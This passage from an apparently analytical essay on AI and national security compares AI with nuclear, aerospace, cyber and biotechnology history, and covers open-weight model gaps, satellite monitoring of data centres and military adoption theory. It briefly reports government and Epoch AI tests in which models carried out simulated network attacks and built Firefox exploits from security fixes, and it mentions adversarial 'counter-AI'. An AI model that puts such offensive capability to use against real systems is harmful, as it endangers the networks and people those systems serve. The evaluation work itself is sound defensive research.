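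The worst case also combines traits that may belong to different software. The destructiveness comes from the most advanced systems, including some that did not yet exist, while the low cost comes from software that was already easy to copy. The profile is only as bad as Allen and Chan feared if the most dangerous systems become cheap and widely available soon after someone develops them. Nobody could measure this delay in 2017, but it is now possible to estimate it fairly well.

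### The profile in 2026

Leading AI systems have become far more expensive to build. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars to construct. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in such infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent in its most expensive year, although it was a single project and AI spending covers a whole industry.

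Using AI is different, largely because of open models, also called open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while developers of closed models keep them private.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared open-weight models with frontier models in July 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. One simulation requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

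The best open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models had caught up somewhat.

They were also cheap. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. The simulations had no active defenders, so they probably overstate how dangerous all the models would be against a well-guarded network.

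Other measurements of the gap vary, but all of them are in months:

| Who measured | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Both Epoch AI figures appear in its *Open-weight models*. A separate analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. Even a gap of 8 to 10 months is very short by historical standards, since the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb, even with excellent spies.

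The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025. AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Complexity, like cost, now differs between training a model and using one. Training a leading model is still hard, but a person who downloads an open one does not need to know how it was made. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the best systems within a year. But being able to download a model does not enable a state to train the next one, so a state that relies on others' open models will stay some months behind, and will fall further behind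 if those developers stop publishing.

#### What satellites can see

Allen and Chan's entry on monitoring is probably the most outdated, because leading AI systems now depend on data centres that are visible from space. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst should look for a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of backup generators, clusters of cooling fans, and a substation. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has loading bays instead. Anyone can buy satellite images that show these features, from about $15 per square kilometre.

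The federation tested the method on a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and on xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In both cases the pictures did not fully match the companies' announcements, so analysts can use such pictures to check official claims as well as to find new sites.

Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which it estimates hold 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. One, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that this site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, cost $6.4 billion and has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. In 2017 it would have been hard to imagine outsiders estimating such figures for a rival country's AI programme.

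The figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment and relied partly on Huawei's own statements, but a company with something to hide would not make such statements. Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a great deal of computing, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. Even analysts who know everything about a building may not know who rents the computers inside.

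A more basic limit is that a data centre looks the same whether it is training a chatbot or a system for planning air strikes. Uranium enrichment can also serve either power stations or bombs, but nuclear inspectors can measure how far it has gone. Small-scale use of AI is even harder to detect, because someone running an open model on an ordinary computer leaves no trace that a satellite could pick up.

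#### Which entries change

Destructive potential stays high, though the evidence for it is now much more direct. In 2017 Allen and Chan reasoned about what software might do, whereas AISI has watched models work through a long attack. Dual-use potential also stays high, because the ability to understand a security fix can also be used to exploit the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI gave the open model GLM 5.3 some security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

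| Dimension | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | High |
| Cost | Varied, potentially low | Very high to build a leading model, low to run an open one |
| Complexity | Varied, potentially low | Very high to build, low to use |
| Dual-use potential | High | High |
| Difficulty of monitoring | High | Moderate for large data centres, high for small sites and for use |

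So cost, complexity and monitoring change only for the most advanced systems. Building one now takes the kind of money and visible construction that used to be typical of nuclear or aerospace programmes. Within about a year, an open model can usually do the same things, and it is then as hard to control as any other software. "Worst-case scenario" was too pessimistic about the newest models but about right for year-old ones.

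The delay gives governments some time. AISI described it as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. But a few months is not long for a hospital or a water company to do this, and nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Problems with the method

The rescoring also shows a weakness in the profiles. Each gives a technology one rating per dimension, although the right rating changes over time. Two bicycle makers built the first aeroplane with their own money, while a modern stealth bomber costs billions. Computers changed in the opposite direction, from military machines that filled rooms to phones that people carry. Comparing AI in 2017 with "aerospace" therefore leaves open which decade of aerospace to use.

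Allen and Chan also chose their cases because the technologies had turned out to be transformative. That makes it hard to learn from them how a government should act when it does not yet know whether a technology will matter. The United States spent about $1 billion and fifteen years on a nuclear-powered bomber before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Including failures like this might have shown more about the danger of expecting too much of a new technology.

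All four cases come from the United States, a very rich country. It may have kept its lead in aerospace because its policies were good, or because it came out of the Second World War with its factories intact and its competitors in ruins. The study cannot separate the two explanations. A comparison with Britain, which built some of the world's first computers and then lost its lead, would have helped.

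The method also compares only four cases on five dimensions, so it is nearly always possible to find some feature that explains why one policy worked and another did not. Allen and Chan assigned the scores themselves, and other scorers could reasonably disagree, especially about catastrophic risk, where the nuclear record can be read as successful deterrence or as a run of lucky escapes.

The most serious difficulty is that the dimensions suit weapons better than general-purpose technologies. The internal combustion engine, for example, is not very destructive, and for most of its history it has been fairly cheap and simple. A government in 1900 could not have predicted from that profile that the engine would produce tanks and bombers and make oil a cause of wars. CNAS compared AI with the combustion engine and electricity for roughly this reason. If that comparison is right, Allen and Chan's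 dimensions will capture AI's dangers as a weapon but miss much of its effect on national power.

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* uses the four cases to look for policies worth considering, and does not claim to offer a formula. Four cases are a good deal better for this purpose than the single one most people use.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Comparisons of AI with a single technology usually use nuclear weapons. The headline of Simonite's article mentioned only "nukes", although the Belfer study gave aerospace, cyber and biotechnology equal standing. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including the Belfer study.

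The critics Hatz discusses mostly object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. A nuclear weapon is one kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, but companies lead in AI. Software is easier to copy and hide than uranium, and it changes faster. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima made the effects of an atomic bomb clear.

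These differences make nuclear institutions hard to copy for AI. A popular proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Hatz found that most of the works on this idea stress its limits. The agency has had difficulty enforcing its rules even for uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Some researchers would have inspectors count AI chips instead, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and counting them does not help once someone has leaked a finished model.

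Hatz nevertheless argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people describe rivalry over AI more exactly. Nuclear history also offers warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Ord argued that even with wartime security, rivals would be close behind, leaving little time.

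Ord's argument has held up well. Open models trail the leading closed models by months, and their developers did not need espionage to get that close. The argument is also a good example of how to use history, because it depends on one specific similarity, the speed at which technical ideas leak, rather than on a general resemblance between AI and the bomb.

Hatz's broader defence of the analogy is less convincing. She counts the comparison as a success when a nuclear policy fits AI, and also when it does not, because people then learn that the policy will not work. The comparison can hardly fail by that standard, and neither could one with railways. Her selection also favours the analogy, because she included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. The 43 works are therefore unlikely to include any by people who thought the comparison pointless.

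Hatz acknowledges the general limits of arguing from history. Nobody can rerun the Cold War with different policies, and there has been only one nuclear age. She credits Allen and Chan, among others, with recognising that such comparisons require humility.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model for governing military AI. In support of this choice, it argues that the risks are comparable in scale, even existential, and that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the argument easier to follow. The paper concedes that no analogy is perfect and that telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties could also be instructive, but leaves them out to keep the argument coherent.

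Familiar comparisons are useful in speeches, but familiarity does not make them more accurate. They may even mislead readers who apply the parts that do not fit. Hatz found that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because so much of it concerns ordinary commercial products, yet the term is common in public debate.

The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that military use of AI, like military use of computers or electricity, is not inherently worrying. The danger lies in particular uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets or AI in nuclear operations, though many harmless uses together could still change warfare a great deal.

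The best way to decide whether a historical comparison is useful is probably to look at what the software does. Nuclear history is clearly relevant to software that advises on a missile launch, but not much help with software that schedules lorry repairs. For everyday safety, aviation may be a better guide than nuclear weapons. Hatz found that researchers who study aviation and nuclear power for lessons on regulating AI domestically are fairly optimistic. They recommend outside inspectors, safety limits that developers must meet in advance, and compulsory reports of accidents and near misses.

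Even the comparison with aviation works mainly for closed models, whose developers can monitor use and change or withdraw a system after an accident. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty type. An open model may have thousands of copies on private computers, and no regulator knows where they are.

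## Lessons and recommendations drawn from the four cases

Allen and Chan drew five lessons from the four technologies and made eleven recommendations for the American government. Each lesson rests on one or two historical episodes, and the history supports some lessons better than others.

### Radical policies after 1945

Allen and Chan's first lesson is that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies. They cite the policies American officials discussed after 1945. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. The Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews,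 called for such a war in a public speech in August 1950, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. One extraordinary policy did last: the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

The history supports the lesson, and so do some later proposals for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt and two co-authors argued that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, if necessary by attacking data centres. But the lesson only predicts that officials will have radical ideas, and doesn't help them choose one. In the 1940s, the same fear led some people to propose sharing control of the bomb and others to propose a war.

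### The 1899 ban on bombing from the air

Allen and Chan also concluded that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but that governments can manage them. Their example was the 1899 Hague treaty against military aircraft, which lapsed after five years and, in their account, did nothing to prevent air war in the First World War. They expected AI to be as tempting as aircraft, and thought it was probably impossible to stop its military use from growing. Allen told Simonite that armed forces around the world had already reached this conclusion.

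The treaty was narrower than this account suggests. The ICRC's copy of the text, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, shows that the ban applied only to wars between the treaty's parties. The Dutch Treaty Database lists France, Germany, Italy and Japan among them.

States renewed the ban in 1907, to last until the end of a third peace conference. Aircraft had improved by then, and the great powers were much less willing to give them up. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, which reprints a legal commentary, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among the states that stayed out. Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify. Britain and the United States were the only great powers that signed and ratified the renewal. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives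 from balloons* lists 27 signatories, 15 of which had ratified it by the time war broke out in 1914.

Most of the states that bombed each other in the First World War were not breaking this promise, because they had declined to renew it. Nor did Italy break it by dropping bombs from an aeroplane on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, since Italy had not signed the renewal and the Ottoman Empire had not ratified it. Ethiopia joined in August 1935, two months before Italy invaded and bombed it, but the treaty gave it no protection because Italy was still not a party. The third conference never met, so the renewal is formally still in force.

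The episode therefore supports a narrower lesson than the one Allen and Chan draw. Great powers gave up a weapon for a few years while it barely worked, and most of them refused to renew the ban once the weapon looked useful. The episode doesn't show whether a ban would have held if all the main air powers had joined it. It also provides no evidence that governments can manage an arms race, a claim better supported by the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

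The 1907 conference also extended the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover air attack, by adding the words "by whatever means." Armies have often broken this rule, but many more of the great powers accepted a limit on how they used aircraft than accepted a ban on bombing from them.

### The Nene engine

The third lesson is that a government must both promote and restrain commercial activity. Allen and Chan illustrated this with the Nene, a jet engine that the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied the engine for their MiG-15 fighter, which shot down American aircraft in the Korean War. Allen and Chan treated the sale as an example of how failing to recognise that a technology is dual-use can lead to deaths.

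But British ministers did recognise it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets might produce copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, approved the sale anyway. Britain had large debts and needed Soviet timber, and Rolls-Royce was confident it could stay several steps ahead of any customer.

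The Minister of Supply told Parliament that the government had let Rolls-Royce sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947, and that none of them was on the secret list (Hansard, 1948). Flight International reported a later official figure of 35 Nenes, along with 30 Derwents, another Rolls-Royce jet engine.

The main mistake was underestimating how quickly the Soviet Union could copy the engines. Even Bevin expected it to take at least three years, but Soviet engineers had copies in the first MiG-15s about 18 months after the first delivery. Britain had been about five years ahead in jet engines in 1946, and a later minister estimated that the sale had cut its lead over the Soviet Union by about two years. That mattered in Korea, where the MiG-15 outclassed every American fighter except the F-86.

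The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a better example of dual use than the Nene, a fighter engine whose buyer was a government. Britain wanted to export the Comet with a newer Rolls-Royce engine, the Avon. The United States feared that Communist agents would steal the engine's secrets from foreign airlines and that Soviet bombers could then reach America and return. Britain proposed safeguards, such as security checks on overseas maintenance staff and British-owned buildings for the spare engines, but American officials thought these were too weak.

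The Americans also had commercial reasons for wanting restrictions on the Comet. According to Smithsonian magazine, an American negotiator privately admitted that the American aircraft industry, which was years behind, was pressing for them. The dispute became moot in 1954, when Britain grounded the Comets after a series of fatal crashes and Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with engines that looked more powerful than the Avon. The Soviets had built these engines without British help, so the restrictions would have cost Britain a lot of money and protected very little.

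A restriction is probably worth imposing only if the rival cannot soon build the same technology. Allen and Chan were right that governments have to balance trade and security, but the hard part is estimating how long a lead will last, and the people who know most about that often have a commercial interest in the answer.

### Safety organisations

The fourth lesson is that governments must set formal goals for safety and provide the resources to meet them. Allen and Chan found that safety improved in all four fields once the government created organisations to work on it. These organisations needed money, good staff and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. Two examples were the Federal Aviation Administration and the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia National Laboratories.

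Sandia set up its department in the late 1960s, after several accidents with nuclear-armed bombers. The engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed, and they developed two protective devices. The "strong link" is a switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which an accident is very unlikely to produce. The "weak link" is a part the weapon can't explode without, designed to fail early in a fire. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it damages the strong link.

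New weapons had these devices from the late 1970s, but many old ones did not. In 1974 Sandia urged the government to modify or retire the older weapons. Until 1990, the Air Force nevertheless kept one type, a short-range missile, on bombers ready for take-off. In 1980 one of these bombers caught fire in North Dakota, and its missiles escaped the flames largely because of the wind direction.

Sandia had the expertise to find the problem but not the authority to make the Air Force fix it. This fits the lesson from Allen and Chan, who named authority as one of the resources a safety organisation needs. Governments are probably less willing to provide authority than any of the other resources.

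The FAA had much more authority, and flying did become very safe, though better engines and radar also helped. But until 1996 the law also required the agency to promote aviation. The FAA also relied on manufacturers to do much of the checking of their own designs. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX this way, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation regulators also have an advantage that an AI safety office might lack, because airliner crashes are widely reported, whereas a mistake by secret intelligence software may never become public.

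### Biological weapons and stealth aircraft

The fifth lesson is that the national interest changes as technology changes. Allen and Chan argued that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 because they were becoming cheaper and simpler. The reasoning makes sense for a rich country with nuclear weapons, which gains little from a second weapon of mass destruction and has a great deal to lose if it shows poorer enemies how to make a cheap one.

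Declassified documents collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) suggest several other motives for the decision. The administration faced growing public criticism of the weapons because of the Vietnam War, and Nixon wanted credit as a peacemaker. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies showing that the weapons were risky and had limited military value.

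Biological weapons also probably had not become much cheaper by 1969, because genetic engineering did not exist yet. The American programme, however, had begun to succeed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended it just when 25 years of work had produced results. That success may have strengthened the case for stopping, since others could have copied a working American weapon, but this argument is not about falling costs.

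Allen and Chan's companion case was stealth aircraft, which the United States developed because they were so hard to copy. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on radar and anti-aircraft missiles, and aircraft that reflected very little radar energy made much of that spending less useful. Lockheed's engineers used equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in the 1960s, but turning them into a working aircraft took money and skills that few countries had. Allen and Chan suggested that the government should look for ways to shape military AI to its advantage too. This is harder with AI because competitors can match it much sooner.

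The end of the American bioweapons programme also seems to be weak evidence against Allen and Chan's view that states will not restrain military AI. A great power did give up a weapon that worked, and a treaty followed three years later, but biological weapons were easy to give up. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An army that gave up AI would lose far more, because AI is useful for almost everything an army does, including translation and repairs. The Soviet Union also cheated, so the treaty restrained the United States much more than it restrained the Soviets.

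For these reasons, states are unlikely to give up military AI as a whole, but they could still ban particular uses. Nixon ended work on biological weapons but let defensive research continue. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, and armies went on using lasers to aim weapons. Allen and Chan accepted that some limits might be possible, since they recommended a study of treaties on AI.

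### The eleven recommendations

Allen and Chan grouped their recommendations under the three goals they had used to judge the older technologies.

| Goal | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve American technological leadership | Pentagon | Hold war games to find disruptive uses of AI |
| | Pentagon | Pay for varied, long-term strategic analysis |
| | Pentagon | Favour research that gives lasting advantages and reduces major risks |
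| | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Invest heavily in "counter-AI" for attack and defence |
| Support peaceful use | DARPA, IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation | Do more basic AI research, with larger budgets |
| | Pentagon | Ask companies and researchers for information on dual-use AI |
| | In-Q-Tel | Work more with AI companies, with a larger budget |
| Mitigate catastrophic risk | National Security Council, Pentagon and State Department | Study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty |
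| | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Set up dedicated AI safety organisations |
| | DARPA | Pay for research on fail-safe AI |
| | National Institute of Standards and Technology and National Security Agency | Look for technical ways to counter forgery |

"Counter-AI" means ways to deceive or disable an enemy's AI systems, and to protect one's own. For example, small changes to an image can make a recognition program misidentify what is in it.

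None of the recommendations would legally limit what AI companies can build or sell, even though one of the lessons is about the need to restrain commercial activity. This is possibly because Matheny, the client, had no power to regulate industry.

The recommendation on In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in start-ups on behalf of the American intelligence agencies, contains an arithmetic error. Allen and Chan compared its $120 million with $75 billion of American venture capital and gave its share as 0.0016 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.16 per cent. That is still small, so the mistake does not ruin the argument, but a share of all venture capital is a poor guide to whether In-Q-Tel could afford the AI investments it needed.

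#### "A RAND Corporation for AI"

Allen and Chan wanted the government to support long-term thinking about AI, as the Air Force had done for nuclear strategy at early RAND. The Air Force gave RAND's researchers steady funding, access to secrets and considerable freedom to change the questions they were given. In the early 1950s, for example, it asked for advice on choosing overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues instead studied whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack, and concluded that most might not. Their work helped make the survival of nuclear forces a central question of American strategy.

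AI would benefit from the same kind of work, because armed forces can buy a system long before anyone understands its wider effects. RAND could get most of the information it needed from one sponsor, but researchers who study AI also need access to companies' unreleased models. A company may not want to pay for conclusions that hurt its business. Matheny later founded a research centre at Georgetown University that did some of this work.

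#### IARPA's questions

Allen and Chan also reproduced the questions that IARPA, under Matheny, asked about proposed research. In shortened form, they are:

- How long would a major rival state need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources need?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would we regret having developed it? Would any first-mover advantage last?
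- How could foreign intelligence services misinterpret the project, and how could we reduce that risk?
- Can we develop defences before the means of attack, or at the same time?
- Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- Which exercises by a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, would help to answer these questions? Whose criticism would you respect?

These questions are the most practical part of the study, because a government can apply them to one project at a time and estimate the answers before it spends the money. They also apply to mistakes in the older cases. The British government could have used the first question before it sold the Nene. The question about misinterpretation fits the bioweapons programme because, as Wampler explains, secret American research after 1969 contributed to Soviet suspicions that the United States had never stopped.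 The CIA also kept a small stock of biological agents in violation of Nixon's order.

The main weakness of IARPA's questions is that people who want funding have a reason to give reassuring answers. The question about red teams helps with this, but only if IARPA consults critics who have no stake in the project. The questions also do not specify which answers should lead IARPA to refuse funding. They cover only government-funded research, so a company can develop the same technology without answering them.

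#### Treaties, safety offices and fail-safe systems

On treaties, Allen and Chan asked only for a study of which uses of AI to restrict. Their cases suggest that a ban is most likely to work if the weapon is of limited use to its owners, the main powers join and cheating is easy to detect. A ban on software that can launch nuclear weapons by itself might meet the first two conditions, because few leaders would want a machine to start a war. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since inspectors could not easily tell whether an order came from a person or a program, and a country could change its software the day after it passed an inspection.

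Allen and Chan wanted safety organisations to examine commercial AI as well as the government's own systems, but they recommended placing these organisations in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Such an office could test software before the armed forces bought it, but would have little power over a company that sold mostly to the public. Sandia's experience suggests that the office might struggle to influence even the Air Force unless it could delay a system that commanders wanted. A year later, Danzig made the fuller case for planning for accidents.

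The recommendation to DARPA was for research on fail-safe systems and on the trade-off between safety and performance. A fail-safe system does no harm when it breaks. Sandia's weak link is a good example, because the engineers knew that fire was a danger and that a weapon disabled by fire was safer than a working one. Similarly, a drone can land when it loses contact with its operator.

Many AI failures are harder to handle by shutting the system down. An image-recognition program can mistake a bus for a missile launcher while every part of it works normally, so there is no fault to trigger a shutdown. Shutting down can also be dangerous. A missile-defence system that switches itself off whenever it is uncertain will probably let some missiles through, while one that stays on may shoot down an airliner.

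## AI as an enabling technology and the balance of power

Allen and Chan compared AI with older technologies to learn how a government should manage it. Michael Horowitz was more interested in which countries would gain power from it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he argued that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon, and that its effect on a country would depend on how well people there used it. The CNAS series, which he helped write, took the same view two months later.

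### Electricity and the combustion engine

Horowitz classified technologies by what people design them to do. A missile damages a target, a telegraph connects people who are far apart, and a railway moves goods. Electricity has no single purpose because engineers build it into other technologies, and AI is similar. It can steer a drone, sort video, or combine reports so that a commander can plan faster. Horowitz complained that discussions of the Third Offset sometimes made AI sound like a munition.

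CNAS pointed out that electricity transformed warfare through radio and radar but also brought smaller changes, such as replacing burning fuses with electric detonators. The combustion engine also changed which resources a country needed, because tanks and lorries could not run without oil. CNAS therefore asked which resource would play the role of oil in the age of AI.

Comparing AI with earlier general-purpose technologies gives little indication of who will win, because in CNAS's own account those technologies led to different outcomes. The First Industrial Revolution gave Britain a lead that others took decades to close, the second produced a contest that no country dominated, and the spread of microelectronics from the 1970s helped the United States pull further ahead.

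CNAS's claim that the First Industrial Revolution enabled Napoleon's mass conscription is doubtful, because France began mass conscription in 1793, before Napoleon took power and when it had little modern industry. Horowitz's own article had used mass mobilisation as an example of a military change that did not come from technology.

The analogy is more useful as a guide to timing. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories got only about half of their mechanical power from electric motors around 1920, some four decades after the first power stations opened. Many owners had just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. If AI follows this pattern, countries that buy it early may wait a long time for the benefits, and those that reorganise around it will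 get more of them.

### The aircraft carrier and adoption capacity

Horowitz had already developed adoption capacity theory to explain why some armed forces adopt new ways of fighting and others do not. In this theory, adoption depends on financial cost and organisational difficulty. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. The organisational difficulty depends on how far an armed force must change its idea of its main task, and on whether the change threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

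When an innovation is inexpensive and requires little organisational change, it spreads quickly and nobody gains much by being first. An expensive innovation favours rich countries. One that requires major organisational change is more dangerous for the leading power, because a force that is already winning has little reason to reorganise.

The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example. Britain invented it in 1918, when the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships. Its admirals therefore wanted aircraft mainly to find targets and report where the shells fell. Japan and the United States had less invested in the battleship, and they used carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own. This use of carriers was hard to copy even after everyone understood it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and the Chinese navy was only starting to become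 competent at it in 2018, after 20 years of work.

Organisation explains much of Britain's lag in carrier aviation, but part of the problem was a decision made outside the Navy. In 1918 the government moved naval aviation into the new Royal Air Force, and the Navy did not fully regain control of its aircraft until 1939. The Navy lost many of its experienced airmen because of this transfer, not because admirals loved battleships. British carrier aircraft still disabled three Italian battleships at Taranto in November 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor.

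Applying the theory to AI, Horowitz expected Project Maven to be easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone footage does not threaten anyone's career. He expected an air force whose leaders fly expensive jets to find large swarms of cheap drones much harder to accept. He also thought that armed forces would have to promote officers who understood algorithms, or no one senior would defend the software.

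The war in Ukraine fits these predictions quite well. Ukraine had few modern aircraft to protect, and in 2024 it made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. But it was also fighting for survival, which can make almost any organisation change.

The main difficulty is measuring organisational capacity in advance. Horowitz admitted this problem in arguments from military culture, which can become circular when an army is judged open to change because it changed. He suggested looking at research spending, the age of the organisation and how broadly it defines its task. These indicators are reasonable, but a defence minister could not tell from any of them whether the army will use the software it buys.

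### Would AI spread quickly?

Horowitz did not know whether military AI would be easy to copy, so he worked through both possibilities.

He expected AI to spread fast if armed forces could use much the same technology as companies. Companies sell their products abroad and imitate each other for profit, and many AI researchers publish their work. Google had released its TensorFlow software to the public in 2015. A country that got ahead would not stay ahead for long, and rivals with equally good systems might compete by building more of them. The advantage would then go to whoever found the best way to use the technology, as Germany did in 1940 against French and British armies that also had tanks, radios and aircraft. Competition would resemble the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century more than the race to the moon, which two governments ran for their own purposes.

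If the most important military uses had no civilian counterpart, the leaders would keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz's example was battle management, in which software coordinates a whole operation faster than people can. Even image recognition might need special protection against jamming and deception before military use. Rivals would need espionage or years of research to copy such systems, so the competition would mostly involve the United States, China and Russia. A leading power that failed to adapt would also lose more.

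In CNAS's *Strategic Innovation and Great Power Competition* (2018), Kania thought AI would probably spread rapidly. She expected commercially driven advances to be difficult to contain and doubted that any country could achieve an uncontested edge.

Finished models have since spread about as fast as Horowitz thought commercial AI might, with open models only months behind the best closed ones. He also suggested that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or close followers, but none of these countries makes one of the strongest general models. Horowitz had allowed for this elsewhere in the article, warning that the cost of computing might exclude all but the wealthiest companies and countries.

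In setting out his two possibilities, he confuses whether a technology is commercial with whether it is cheap to make. Railways, his example of a commercial technology that spread quickly, were expensive, but many countries could raise the money. Leading AI models are commercial products that very few companies can afford to build but almost anyone can use.

Battle management has also proved more commercial than Horowitz expected. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir. The system helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets, and Palantir sells related software to hospitals and manufacturers.

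### Six elements of national power

CNAS offered six candidates for the oil of the AI age, though it said that it was too early to be sure.

| Element | Why CNAS thought it mattered |
|---|---|
| Data | Machine learning works better with large amounts of the right kind |
| Talent | Few people could build advanced systems, and new PhDs could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year |
| Computing resources | Building original systems takes a lot of expensive hardware |
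| Organisations that can adopt AI | Good software is of little use without trained staff and a plan |
| Cooperation between government and companies | Private companies, not governments, lead the field |
| Willingness to act | A country may limit AI to protect privacy or other values |

Data received the most attention at the time and was one reason many people expected China to do well. Kania cited forecasts that China would hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 per cent by 2030. But CNAS warned that data, unlike oil, is not interchangeable. Even a billion phone records will not train a program to recognise a missile launcher. Kania added that the PLA might struggle to collect useful data on its own and enemy forces, and that synthetic data might make the size of a country's stockpile matter less.

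The warnings proved more accurate than the forecast. China's huge stock of domestic data has not given it a clear lead, because today's leading language models were trained largely on internet text, which companies in many countries can collect.

Computing resources have mattered more than CNAS's list suggests. Daniels and Chang, writing in 2021 for the Georgetown research centre that Matheny founded, noted that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They added that the inputs for making the most advanced AI chips came mostly from the United States and its allies. The list has no separate entry for making chips or for the electricity to run them, both of which now limit how fast a country can build data centres.

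The list also has no weights, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on universities or on chips. Daniels and Chang doubted that a general measure of power was possible, because the value of each element depends on the opponent and the kind of conflict. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one.

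Daniels and Chang thought that AI might also change what states want, as industrialisation had. Before industrialisation, conquering land was one of the main ways for a state to get richer. Afterwards, a state could grow by making its factories more productive. They offered the idea about AI as a starting point for research, not as a forecast.

#### Software or hardware?

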